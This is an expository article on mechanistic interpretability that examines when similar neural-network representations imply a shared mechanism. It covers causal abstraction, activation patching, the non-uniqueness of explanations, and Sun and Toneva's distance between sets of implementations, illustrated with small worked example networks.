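# When similar representations show that two neural networks share a mechanism

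## Circuits, interpretations and representations

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone with the network's files can read every intermediate number, but the numbers alone explain very little about the procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of machine-learning research that tries to work out that procedure from the numbers: which parts of the network matter for a given problem, what those parts compute, and how the results combine.

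The work is slow even for one network, so it would help to know whether two networks solve the same problem in the same way without first having to analyze both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formalizes this question. Two networks can be compared at three levels. Activations are the numbers a network holds while it processes an input. A circuit is the set of connected parts that produces the output. An interpretation is the algorithm a person would write down to explain the circuit. Activations are the easiest to compare, because a program can do it without anyone understanding either network. But people usually want to know about the circuit or the algorithm, and it is far from obvious that networks with similar activations also share those.

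Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because every layer reads it and adds its output back to it. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are small feed-forward networks that work on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

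### The network as a causal model

A deterministic causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each. In Sun and Toneva's version there is one input variable U, a list of hidden variables v₁ to vₘ, and one function per hidden variable:

vₖ = fₖ(Pa(vₖ), U)

Here Pa(vₖ), the parents of vₖ, are hidden variables computed before vₖ. The value of U determines every other value, and there are no loops. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition and also allows loops, but a single pass through a transformer has none.

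The analyst chooses the variables. At one extreme, the whole network is a single variable, v₁ = h(U), where h is the function from input to output. At the other, each neuron is a variable, and the model has roughly a billion of them. People who study transformers often choose something in between, with one variable for the output of each attention head, one for each MLP, and one for the residual stream after each layer. These variables correspond to components of the architecture, but the computation may not be divided the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads tend to respond to several unrelated things.

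A task is the set of inputs on which one studies the network, and it is usually narrow. A common example is indirect-object identification, where the text mentions two people, one of them hands something over, and the network must name the other. A circuit for a task is a causal model with real-valued hidden variables, one of which equals the network's output on every input in the task.

Many researchers reserve the word "circuit" for the smallest such graph. Sun and Toneva drop that requirement. Under their definition, every network has at least one circuit, the network itself. It also has infinitely many others, because one can double a variable and halve it at the next step, or add a variable that no later step uses.

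### Interventions

Observing a network's activations shows which ones are correlated, but finding out which ones the output depends on requires an intervention. An intervention replaces the function that computes a hidden variable with another function and recomputes everything downstream. In the simplest case, the new function is a constant, so the variable takes a fixed value regardless of its parents' values.

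Activation patching is the usual form of intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and stores the value of some component, then runs it on a base input and overwrites that component with the stored value. If the output changes, the component matters for the difference between the two inputs. Geiger and colleagues formally define the same operation as an "interchange intervention". Patching has an advantage over setting a component to zero because the network does produce the patched value on some input.

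Sun and Toneva used patching to find a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it words paired with their parts of speech (tree:noun, run:verb), followed by a last word without a label, and stored each attention head's output at that last word. They then shuffled the labels so that the examples were misleading, ran the model again, and put each head's stored output back in to measure how far the scores returned towards the right answer. The ten heads that stood out, all in the first eight layers, served as the circuit for the task.

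### From circuit to interpretation

Causal abstraction links a list of ten heads to the algorithm they are hypothesised to implement, which the list alone does not provide. It is a theory of when a coarse causal model correctly describes a detailed one. The theory applies to interpretability because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, any program can be written as a causal model. The network is the detailed model and the hypothesised algorithm is the coarse one.

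Geiger and colleagues work through a small case in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ for "the first pair matches" and Y₂ for "the second pair matches", and it answers True when Y₁ equals Y₂. They place this algorithm next to a network with hand-picked weights, which has eight input neurons, two for each shape, and eight neurons in its first hidden layer.

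An alignment specifies which parts of the network stand for which variables of the algorithm, and how to translate their values. Here, the first four hidden neurons stand for Y₁ and the other four for Y₂. The alignment assigns no variable to the later hidden neurons, and the output neuron with the larger value gives the answer.

The algorithm abstracts the network only if the alignment passes two tests. The observation test requires that, on any input, translating the network's values gives the values the algorithm computes. The intervention test requires that changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. For example, on the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. If we patch the four neurons for Y₁ with their values from an input whose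 first pair differs, the corresponding change in the algorithm sets Y₁ to False. Both variables are then False, so the algorithm's answer becomes True. The network's answer must also become True, and with these weights it does.

An interpretation is a causal model that abstracts a circuit in this sense and whose output stays within some error η of the circuit's output across the task. Its variables may be symbols such as True and False. Trained networks seldom pass the intervention test perfectly, so researchers report a score, such as the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the score is just ordinary accuracy, so any evidence beyond accuracy comes from patching between different inputs. A high score does not show that an interpretation is the only valid one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*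 (2025) showed, using small networks trained on logic gates, that a network can have several perfect circuits and that a circuit can have several valid interpretations.

A model's representation is its activations at each layer, as functions of the input. For a transformer, this is normally the residual stream after each layer. Sun and Toneva treat the representation as an abstraction too, a very simple one in which the layers form a chain, each depending only on the one before. They also require that linear maps can recover the output from every layer, and every layer from the output, with small error. The chain records what each layer holds, but not which component wrote a given number or which later component reads it.

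### Two networks with the same activations

That omission matters even in a network of five units. Suppose networks P and Q both take three numbers a, b and c and have the same first layer, with units that hold

a, b, c, a+b, b+c.

Network P outputs (a+b)+c by adding its fourth unit to its third, while network Q outputs a+(b+c) by adding its first unit to its fifth. On the input 1, 2, 3, the units in both networks have the values 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, and both networks output 6.

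The unit a+b has the value 7 on the input (5, 2, 3). If we patch in that value, P uses it and outputs 7+3 = 10, while Q doesn't use the unit and still outputs 6. If we instead patch the unit b+c with 11, its value on the input (1, 2, 9), Q's output changes and P's stays at 6.

| Run on the input 1, 2, 3 | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 6 | 6 |
| Unit a+b set to 7 | 10 | 6 |
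| Unit b+c set to 11 | 6 | 12 |

More data would not distinguish P from Q, because their first layers have the same activations on every possible input, and their outputs are also the same. Any similarity measure that uses only activations will therefore show a perfect match. The networks differ in their output weights, which are (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) for P and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) for Q. Subtracting Q's weights from P's gives (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1). Applied to the first layer, this difference gives −a + c + (a+b) − (b+c), which is zero for all a, b and c. Patching reveals the difference because it puts the units into a combination that no input produces.

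P and Q do the same thing if we describe them only as adding three numbers. They can also be made to agree in a less obvious way. In Q, the first unit plus the fifth minus the third always equals a+b. If we treat this combination as a single variable and patch it to 7 while the other four units keep their values, Q's first unit has to change from 1 to 5. The output is then 5+5 = 10, exactly as in P. Geiger and colleagues allow patches of this kind, on quantities spread over several units, and under such an alignment Q also fits the interpretation (a+b)+c. P and Q therefore have different mechanisms only if each variable of the algorithm must correspond to whole units. "Same mechanism" has no definite meaning until we fix a level of description and a set of permitted alignments.

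### Sufficient and necessary

The claim that similar representations are sufficient for a shared mechanism is easy to confuse with the claim that they are necessary. If they are sufficient, models with matching activations have matching algorithms, so someone can certify that two models work alike by showing that their activations match. To show that two models work differently by pointing to a mismatch in their activations, someone needs the second claim, that models with matching algorithms must also have matching activations.

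P and Q, with alignments to whole units, show that similar representations alone do not guarantee a shared mechanism. A shared mechanism also does not require similar representations. Suppose network R's first layer holds a, b, c, a+b and the product ab. R outputs (a+b)+c, as P does, and never uses the product. On inputs 1, 2, 3, its first layer is 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and its output is 6; setting the a+b unit to 7 changes the output to 10. Any patch to the units R uses has the same effect on its output as the same patch in P. But no weighted sum of P's units equals ab on all inputs, so linear regression cannot predict all of R's activations exactly from P's. How much this error lowers the similarity score depends on the measure.

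Both claims can be defended, but only under certain conditions. Sun and Toneva prove a bound in each direction. Each bound includes other terms besides the distance between representations, and these must be small for the bound to be informative about a particular pair of models.

### Why anyone wants the guarantee

If researchers could show that two models share an interpretation without knowing what it is, an analysis of one would also apply to the other. Sun and Toneva call this a reduction and see two uses for it.

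One use is to study a small model in place of a large one. They tested this on indirect-object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models trained at several sizes. Their method grouped the 160-million-parameter model with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which is about seventeen times larger. Earlier circuit analyses by other researchers had already concluded that the two share an interpretation on this task, so the result could be checked. Without such analyses, a researcher would interpret the small model and apply that interpretation to the large one. This use depends on sufficiency and applies only to the task tested.

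The other use is to let a simple task stand in for part of a complicated one. Nobody can write down an algorithm for predicting the next word of arbitrary text, and a search for the circuit may well return the entire model. But some next tokens seem to depend mostly on grammar. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's activations when it predicts various kinds of token with those of its part-of-speech circuit. The activations for full stops, question marks and closing brackets were more similar to the circuit's than those for tokens in general, while the activations for articles and prepositions were not. Both uses still require someone to interpret the simpler side, because a proof of equivalence doesn't provide an algorithm.

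The alternative is to find the circuit afresh for every model, which is computationally hard as well as laborious. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for an MLP and a single input, deciding whether some set of at most u neurons can reproduce the output on its own is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem falls into a class thought to be harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. The version with activation patching is also NP-hard.

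These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Since transformers contain MLPs, the results bear on any neuron-by-neuron search through a transformer. It is still an open question whether finding a circuit with no superfluous neurons is hard when the circuit's size does not matter. An efficient algorithm can find a circuit that works on a given input and identify one neuron whose removal breaks it, but the rest of the circuit may include any number of superfluous neurons.

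Sun and Toneva avoid the search for a minimal circuit, because their method needs only a set of components that do not matter, and patching can score components one by one. This is much easier, but it can miss redundancy. If either of two heads can take over when the other fails, both look dispensable when tested separately, yet removing them together breaks the output. Testing any one combination takes little compute. Adolfi and colleagues also show that checking that every combination up to a given size is harmless is intractable in general, although it becomes manageable when the set of suspect components is small.

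## Fixing the level of description

As we saw with networks P and Q, the question of whether two networks run the same algorithm is incomplete until we specify which variables the algorithm has and where in a network they may be located. If we leave either unspecified, it is very easy to conclude that they do.

### One network, tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one input is true). An explanation here is a combination of logic gates, plus a statement of which neurons carry out each gate.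 Several formulas compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They counted 56 that a network of this depth could implement.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these layer by layer and listed the logic gates each neuron could stand for, often several. Suppose a neuron computes a+b, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if everything above 0 counts as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The labels on later neurons must follow from the labels on earlier ones, which removes some combinations. Even so, the 85 subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether.

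The researchers started from the algorithm. They took a formula, looked for groups of neurons that could act as its intermediate gates, and tested them by patching. They tried only two formulas. Both passed with perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places. The subnetwork, its interpretation, the algorithm and the algorithm's location were therefore all non-unique.

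These four results are not equally serious for someone comparing networks. The count of 159 treats one formula in two places as two explanations, but someone who only wants to know whether two networks share an algorithm could accept either place. It matters much more that two different formulas passed. If one analyst explained this network with one formula and a colleague explained an exact copy with the other formula, both would report perfect scores, and together they would conclude that identical networks run different algorithms.

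The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts from formulas. The larger figures are undercounts because the search skipped subnetworks that used more than about 70% of the components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of a formula, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because less of the network was unused, but the decline was not statistically significant beyond four gates.

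Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't show how many explanations a language model would have. The researchers accept that the problem might be smaller in large models, but they want anyone who believes this to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

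### When the alignment does the computing

Méloux and colleagues matched gates to groups of whole neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied alignments that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. The alignment map re-encodes the activations as an equally long list of new numbers and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. To patch a variable, researchers re-encode the activations, swap in that variable's numbers from another input, and convert the result back into activations.

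With no limit on the re-encoding, they prove that any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer. A language model may have a few tokens that it can never rank first, though this seems to be rare in practice.
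- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The patches must also use values that come from real inputs, as in ordinary activation patching.

The proof constructs the map so that each new real number encodes everything the layer holds, which is possible because the inputs are countable. The number assigned to the variable Y₁ therefore determines both the value of Y₁ and everything else about the input. Patching combines a code from one input with codes from another, usually in a combination that no input produces, and we can choose which activations that combination converts back into. The codes contain enough information to compute what the algorithm would answer after the patch, so we choose activations that make the network give that answer.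 The patching test then succeeds every time.

The network contributes to this success only in that each answer can be produced from some set of its activations. The map supplies the rest of the computation, like a lookup table filled in afterwards. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't imply that such a map could be learned from a limited amount of data.

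They therefore trained and compared maps that select whole neurons, linear maps, and non-linear maps built from a small invertible neural network. They scored each map by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches that succeeded, on inputs held out from training.

One task was the comparison of two pairs described earlier, with vectors instead of shapes and a three-layer MLP. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the network holds these two variables early on and combines them later. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on an MLP with random weights. But an algorithm that only copies the first vector and computes the answer at the end stayed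 near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small to achieve the fit that is possible under the theorem.

The other task was indirect-object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single intermediate variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. For the 410-million model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. By contrast, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came near 100% only at the end of training.

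The random models are the most serious problem for comparing networks, because a trained model and a random one can both get a perfect score for the same algorithm, and nobody would say that the random one has learned it. Sutter and colleagues exposed the problem with a further test, in which they trained the map on one set of names, tested it on another, and got a low score. Held-out sentences that reuse the training names are evidently too easy a test.

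### Equal outputs are enough

That theorem concerns one network and one algorithm. Sun and Toneva also prove a three-part result about two networks, h₁ and h₂, with circuits K₁ and K₂, that give the same outputs on a task. Each part rules out a different way of defining "the same algorithm" without fixing the variables.

**A shared abstraction.** Because h₁ and h₂ agree on the task, the same causal model with a single variable, v_out = h(U), fits both networks. The alignment matches input to input and output to output and leaves out everything in between, so only interventions on the input and the output have counterparts. Sharing some interpretation is therefore too weak a standard for saying that two networks run the same algorithm. By that standard, any two programs that sort a list use the same algorithm, "return the sorted list".

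**A shared implementation.** A single network can always implement both circuits, so the existence of one doesn't show that they share a mechanism. For example, a network could run K₁ and K₂ side by side and average their outputs. Because those outputs are equal, the average is the same as either one, and the new network behaves like the old ones. We would find K₁ with an alignment restricted to the first half of the network and K₂ with one restricted to the second half.

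In the example of P and Q, if we set a+b to 7 in the combined network, the average is 8, while P alone would output 10. The construction avoids this mismatch because the alignment may ignore such a patch or read K₁'s output before the averaging. An assessor can reject the construction by requiring that the algorithm's output correspond to the network's final output and that patches to intermediate variables count.

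A stricter proposal requires a one-to-one translation between the values of all the variables in one circuit and the values of all the variables in the other, and this translation must respect interventions. Sun and Toneva call this a bijective translation, and it amounts to a relabelling. They argue that one exists whenever each circuit has at least one unused variable, meaning one that never affects the output.

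The argument relies on the fact that, for any n and m, lists of n real numbers can be matched one-to-one with lists of m real numbers. The idea is to interleave decimal digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, from which both can be recovered. The translation matches the two outputs directly, then packs all of K₁'s working variables into K₂'s unused variable and all of K₂'s working variables into K₁'s unused variable.

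Sun and Toneva don't write out the remaining check, that interventions translate properly, which they describe as easy. It does need some leeway, because an unused variable can't affect K₂'s output, so a patch that changes K₁'s output has to translate into one that also resets K₂'s output. The packing also can't be continuous when the two lists have different lengths. Requiring alignments to be continuous would therefore block it, unless the unused variable was already large enough to hold everything unpacked.

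The condition about unused variables excludes almost nothing, because anyone can add an unused variable to a circuit. So if "the same algorithm" means that some choice of variables and alignment makes two networks match, then all networks with the same outputs run the same algorithm, and comparing their algorithms is no different from comparing their outputs.

This is why Sun and Toneva speak of interpretations, which belong to a chosen level of description, and avoid the word "algorithm", which suggests something independent of any level. They accept that one network will have several interpretations, and compare the sets of implementations that belong to them. This approach still requires restricting the alignments. They show that two interpretations have exactly the same implementations if each abstracts the other and if translating a permitted alignment from one interpretation to the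 other always gives a permitted alignment. The second condition is met automatically if every alignment is allowed, but allowing only linear alignments rules out translations that rely on digit-packing.

### Choosing the restrictions

An assessor has to choose the restrictions before looking at the results and apply the same ones to both networks. The strictest common choice is to let variables correspond only to whole units, such as neurons or attention heads. This rules out lookup tables in the alignment map and keeps P and Q distinguishable, but it can miss a variable that a network uses.

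Linear maps are the usual compromise. They allow a variable to be spread over many neurons, but they rule out the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Researchers have found language models that place the days of the week on a circle, and a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. A linear map fails when the codes for two variables are mixed non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings in trained networks. They lean towards linearity in the Pythia case because the linear score followed the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

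One could also allow non-linear maps up to some level of complexity, but nobody has a principled way to choose that level, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. They never settled it, but it produced some useful habits, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and reporting accuracy at each level of complexity. Both apply to alignment maps too. In the 410-million Pythia model, one-layer and two-layer non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later in training, so a curve of score against complexity would have distinguished the trained model from the random one when the eight-layer map could not. It also seems sensible to run any alignment on a copy of the network with random weights, and to discount the original network's score by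 whatever the copy gets.

None of these limits on the map excludes the one-variable model. To exclude it, the assessor must specify which intermediate variables an interpretation has to contain and which interventions count. The variables can come from existing theory about the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, proposes using linguistics in this way, and its slides cite Sutter and colleagues' result as an example of the problem. Phonological rules and syntactic dependencies would serve as falsifiable templates that specify the variables in advance. This seems promising for grammar but much less helpful for tasks that have no developed theory, which probably include most of what a language model does.

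The set of inputs also has to be fixed. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, one participant takes a model with a valid abstraction on inputs 1 to n and builds a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but, on input n+1, outputs something the abstraction does not allow. A match on one task therefore does not guarantee a match on inputs outside it.

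In Sun and Toneva's own test, the researcher sets the level less directly, by choosing how to disturb components that seem not to matter. These disturbances generate variants of each network, and the choice of disturbances determines which interpretations are compared. In their theory, a wider class of alignments also weakens the guarantee that similar representations can give, because it enlarges the set of implementations.

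### Testing the intermediate steps

Another kind of restriction adds requirements that an interpretation must meet. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes four such requirements from program analysis. It divides a network t into a sequence of components, such as layers, and the interpretation into the same number of steps. For each position i, a function αᵢ translates activations into symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations.

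In the axioms, sᵢ(x) is the network's activations after component i on input x, and rᵢ is what the rest of the network computes from them. The function hᵢ is step i of the interpretation, and zᵢ(x) is the interpretation's state after running from the start through step i. Each equation in the axioms must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

| Axiom | Must hold at every position i |
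|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ(x)) = zᵢ(x) |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | rᵢ(γᵢ(zᵢ(x))) = t(x) |
| Component replaceability | rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁(x))))) = t(x) |

The two equivalence axioms compare internal states, whereas interchange-intervention accuracy compares only final outputs and so can fail to detect that an interpretation reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps. The two replaceability axioms require the output to stay the same when part of the interpretation is substituted into the network.

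In each pair, the component version tests one step at a time, starting from the network's real state, while the prefix version lets errors accumulate. Ten steps, each wrong on 1% of inputs, could produce an interpretation that is wrong on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a transformer trained on modular addition supplied evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

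The checks take little work. One counts violations on a set of test inputs, which don't need labels, and computes a confidence interval for ε. With no violations in 1,000 inputs, for example, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.4%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular-addition model and to a small transformer that they trained to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be satisfied. They found that the second model first parses the formula into clauses and then tries possible assignments of true and false, and report that both interpretations meet the axioms.

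Even with the axioms, we still need to restrict the translations. We can interpret any network in which different inputs always produce different activations as copying the input unchanged at every step until the last, where it produces the right answer. If αᵢ recovers the input from the activations and γᵢ returns the activations that the network has on that input, all four equations hold exactly, but we have learned nothing about how the network works. Palumbo and colleagues describe the four axioms as necessary but possibly insufficient. The axioms are most useful together with a limit on how complex αᵢ and γᵢ can be.

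### Judging an explanation by its use

Méloux and colleagues themselves set out a case against worrying about uniqueness. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities and make the same predictions.

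A dispute over patching raised a similar point. Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can change a network's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that they could still use the explanation to predict and control behaviour, which is what they wanted from it.

For a single network, this reply is fairly convincing. Both XOR formulas passed the patching test, so an engineer could use either one to correctly predict the effect of patching the neurons it names.

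The pragmatic view works less well for two networks, because the verdict on whether they share a mechanism depends on which explanation the assessor picked for each. It can still handle this case, but only if the assessor says what the comparison is for. If the aim is to predict outputs on the task, equal outputs are enough and the assessor need not discuss mechanisms. If the aim is to find a harmful behaviour in a small model and disable it in a large one by switching off the corresponding heads, the two models have to respond alike when those heads are switched off. The purpose then determines which variables and interventions count, and even a high-scoring alignment is useless if it spreads a variable over parts of the network that nobody intends to change.

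## Defining equivalence through sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations so that the verdict doesn't depend on which interpretation an assessor picks for each network. They call two interpretations equivalent if every circuit that implements either one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva measure distances between circuits rather than between interpretations. A circuit's variables are real numbers, so they have natural distances between them. Earlier work by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measured distances between interpretations. It judged a high-level causal model by how far its predicted states were from the translated states of the detailed model. That works for a variable such as sea surface temperature, one of their examples, but it is much harder to say how far "the first pair matches" is from "the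 list is sorted". Sun and Toneva also point out that someone would first have to write down both interpretations, which is the work they want to avoid.

### Which circuits count as implementations

Fix a circuit's input U and its list of variables V, and let the functions F that compute those variables change. V and U play the part of an architecture, and F plays the part of its weights. An alignment class Π is the set of alignments that the assessor permits from V to the variables of an interpretation A. The functions F are an implementation of A if at least one permitted alignment makes A an interpretation of the resulting circuit, with an output error below η. Sun and Toneva write the set of all implementations as

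Π⁻¹(A) = { F : A is an interpretation of (V, U, F) under some π in Π, with error below η }.

The five-unit networks P, Q and R from earlier can be checked against two interpretations. The left-first interpretation has an intermediate variable X = a+b and gives the answer X+c. The right-first interpretation has Y = b+c and gives a+Y. If an alignment must assign each variable to one whole unit that holds exactly its value, P implements the left-first interpretation. So does R, whose fifth unit holds a product that it never uses. Q has an a+b unit but ignores it, so it implements only the right-first interpretation.

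### Distance, equivalence and compression

The distance d(F, G) between two implementations measures how much the values of their variables differ across all inputs in the task. Sun and Toneva leave the exact metric open, and the examples below use the largest difference in any variable on any input. Strictly speaking, d is a pseudometric, so two different circuits can be at distance zero.

The Hausdorff distance extends d to sets. For each member of either set, find the nearest member of the other set, and then take the largest of these nearest distances:

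d_H(S₁, S₂) = max( sup over F in S₁ of inf over G in S₂ of d(F, G), sup over G in S₂ of inf over F in S₁ of d(F, G) ).

Here sup and inf are the largest and smallest values, or the limits that the values approach if none of them is largest or smallest. Interpretive equivalence is this distance between the two sets of implementations:

d_interp(A₁, A₂) = d_H( Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂) ).

The name is a little confusing, since a smaller number means that the interpretations are closer to equivalent. Two interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if the number is below ε. Interpretive compression is the diameter of a single set, where K is the circuit that supplies the variables:

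κ(A, K, Π) = sup over F and G in Π⁻¹(A) of d(F, G).

Suppose each implementation is a point on a line. Interpretation 1 has implementations at 0 and 1, and interpretation 2 has them at 0 and 3, so their compressions are 1 and 3. The point 0 is in both interpretations, so it has an exact match. The point 1 is a distance of 1 from its nearest match in interpretation 2, which is 0, and the point 3 is a distance of 2 from its nearest match in interpretation 1, which is 1. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these distances, 2. The interpretations are not equivalent, even though they share the implementation at 0.

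If two interpretations share an implementation, the Hausdorff distance between them cannot exceed the larger of their compressions, which is 3 here, because every other implementation can be matched to the shared one. But a single outlier can determine the distance. If interpretation 2 also had an implementation at 100, the distance would rise from 2 to 99.

Computer scientists had already compared software specifications similarly. In *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012) treat a specification as the set of systems that satisfy it. One example specification requires an email system to receive each message within one to three units of time and allows it up to five units to check the message. To compare two specifications, they find the greatest distance from any system allowed by one to the nearest system allowed by the other, and they measure each direction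 separately. On the line above, the distance is 1 from interpretation 1 to interpretation 2 and 2 in the other direction.

Keeping the directions separate would also help when one interpretation is a more detailed version of another. For example, "sort the list by merging shorter sorted lists" is a special case of "sort the list". Sun and Toneva prove that an interpretation of an interpretation is also an interpretation of the underlying circuit, although the output error can double. If the permitted alignments and error tolerance accommodate this, every network that sorts by merging implements both descriptions, and the distance from the detailed description to the general one is zero. The distance in the other direction may be large, because other networks sort differently. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, so it can't distinguish an interpretation that refines another from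 one that conflicts with it.

### How much an interpretation leaves open

Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. In the first, the interpretation is the circuit K itself, and each variable can be aligned only with itself. K is then the only implementation, and the compression is zero. Any equivalent interpretation must have exactly the same weights, so a network that doubled one variable and halved it at the next step would count as having a different mechanism.

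At the other extreme, the interpretation is the one-variable model v_out = h(U) and every alignment is permitted. Every circuit that gives the right outputs is then an implementation, and compression is at its maximum. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that permitting every alignment has much the same effect on a detailed interpretation.

Useful interpretations lie between these extremes. A simpler interpretation is easier to understand, but it specifies less of the circuit, so more circuits implement it and it is harder to say anything about all of them. Permitting more alignments or a larger output error also adds implementations, which never reduces compression. The added implementations can move two interpretations closer together, making them look more alike, or further apart. On the line, giving interpretation 1 an extra implementation at 3 would reduce the distance from 2 to 1,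 while an extra implementation at 10 would increase it to 7.

Unused parts add a lot of compression. The fifth unit of R could hold any value without affecting the output, so the left-first interpretation has infinite compression on these variables unless something limits the unit's values. Trained networks have many parts that contribute nothing to a given task, so Sun and Toneva expected substantial compression in the larger networks they built for their experiments. When they derive their bounds, they let d measure only a chosen part of the activations, which can keep compression finite if that part excludes the unused units.

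### Equal activations and different responses

The distance d compares what two circuits compute on ordinary inputs, not how they respond to interventions. P and Q have identical activations, so d(P, Q) = 0 even though they respond differently to patches. Sun and Toneva do not discuss a case like this, and the consequences below are deductions from their definitions.

The left-first and right-first interpretations are not equivalent even though the distance between P and Q is zero, because the Hausdorff distance depends on all their implementations. R implements the left-first interpretation, and on the input 1, 2, 3 its hidden units hold 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Any implementation of the right-first interpretation must have a unit that holds b+c = 5 on this input. The closest value in R is 3, so R differs from every right-first implementation by at least 2, and the distance between the two interpretations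 is therefore at least 2.

Interventions still matter because they determine which circuits belong to each set. R is in the left-first set because it responds correctly when someone patches its a+b unit. Once the sets are fixed, the comparison relies on activations alone.

The method can fail if the sets leave out circuits like R. Suppose someone freezes the first layer of P and Q and lets only the output weights vary. Every network in this family that adds correctly has the same activations, so the distance between the two interpretations is zero. But P implements only the left-first interpretation and Q only the right-first one, so the interpretations are not equivalent under the original principle. The family also contains a network that implements both, if patches to units outside the alignment don't count. It adds its fourth and fifth units and subtracts its second, giving (a+b)+(b+c)−b.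 On the input 1, 2, 3, setting a+b to 7 gives 10, as in P, and setting b+c to 11 gives 12, as in Q.

Freezing a layer is narrower than Sun and Toneva's definition, which lets every function vary. In practice, though, nobody can list every implementation, and a sample will include only the variations someone thought to make. To separate these two interpretations, the sample has to vary a unit that only one of the networks uses, such as the b+c unit, which Q depends on.

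One could instead build interventions into the distance. Beckers and colleagues define such a distance for two causal models M₁ and M₂ that have the same variables and differ only in their functions:

d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over allowed interventions i and inputs u of d( M₁(u, i), M₂(u, i) ).

Here M(u, i) is the state of the model after intervention i on input u, and d compares two states. For P and Q, the patch that sets b+c to 11 gives outputs of 6 and 12, so d_max is at least 6. It can be larger, depending on which other patches the assessor allows.

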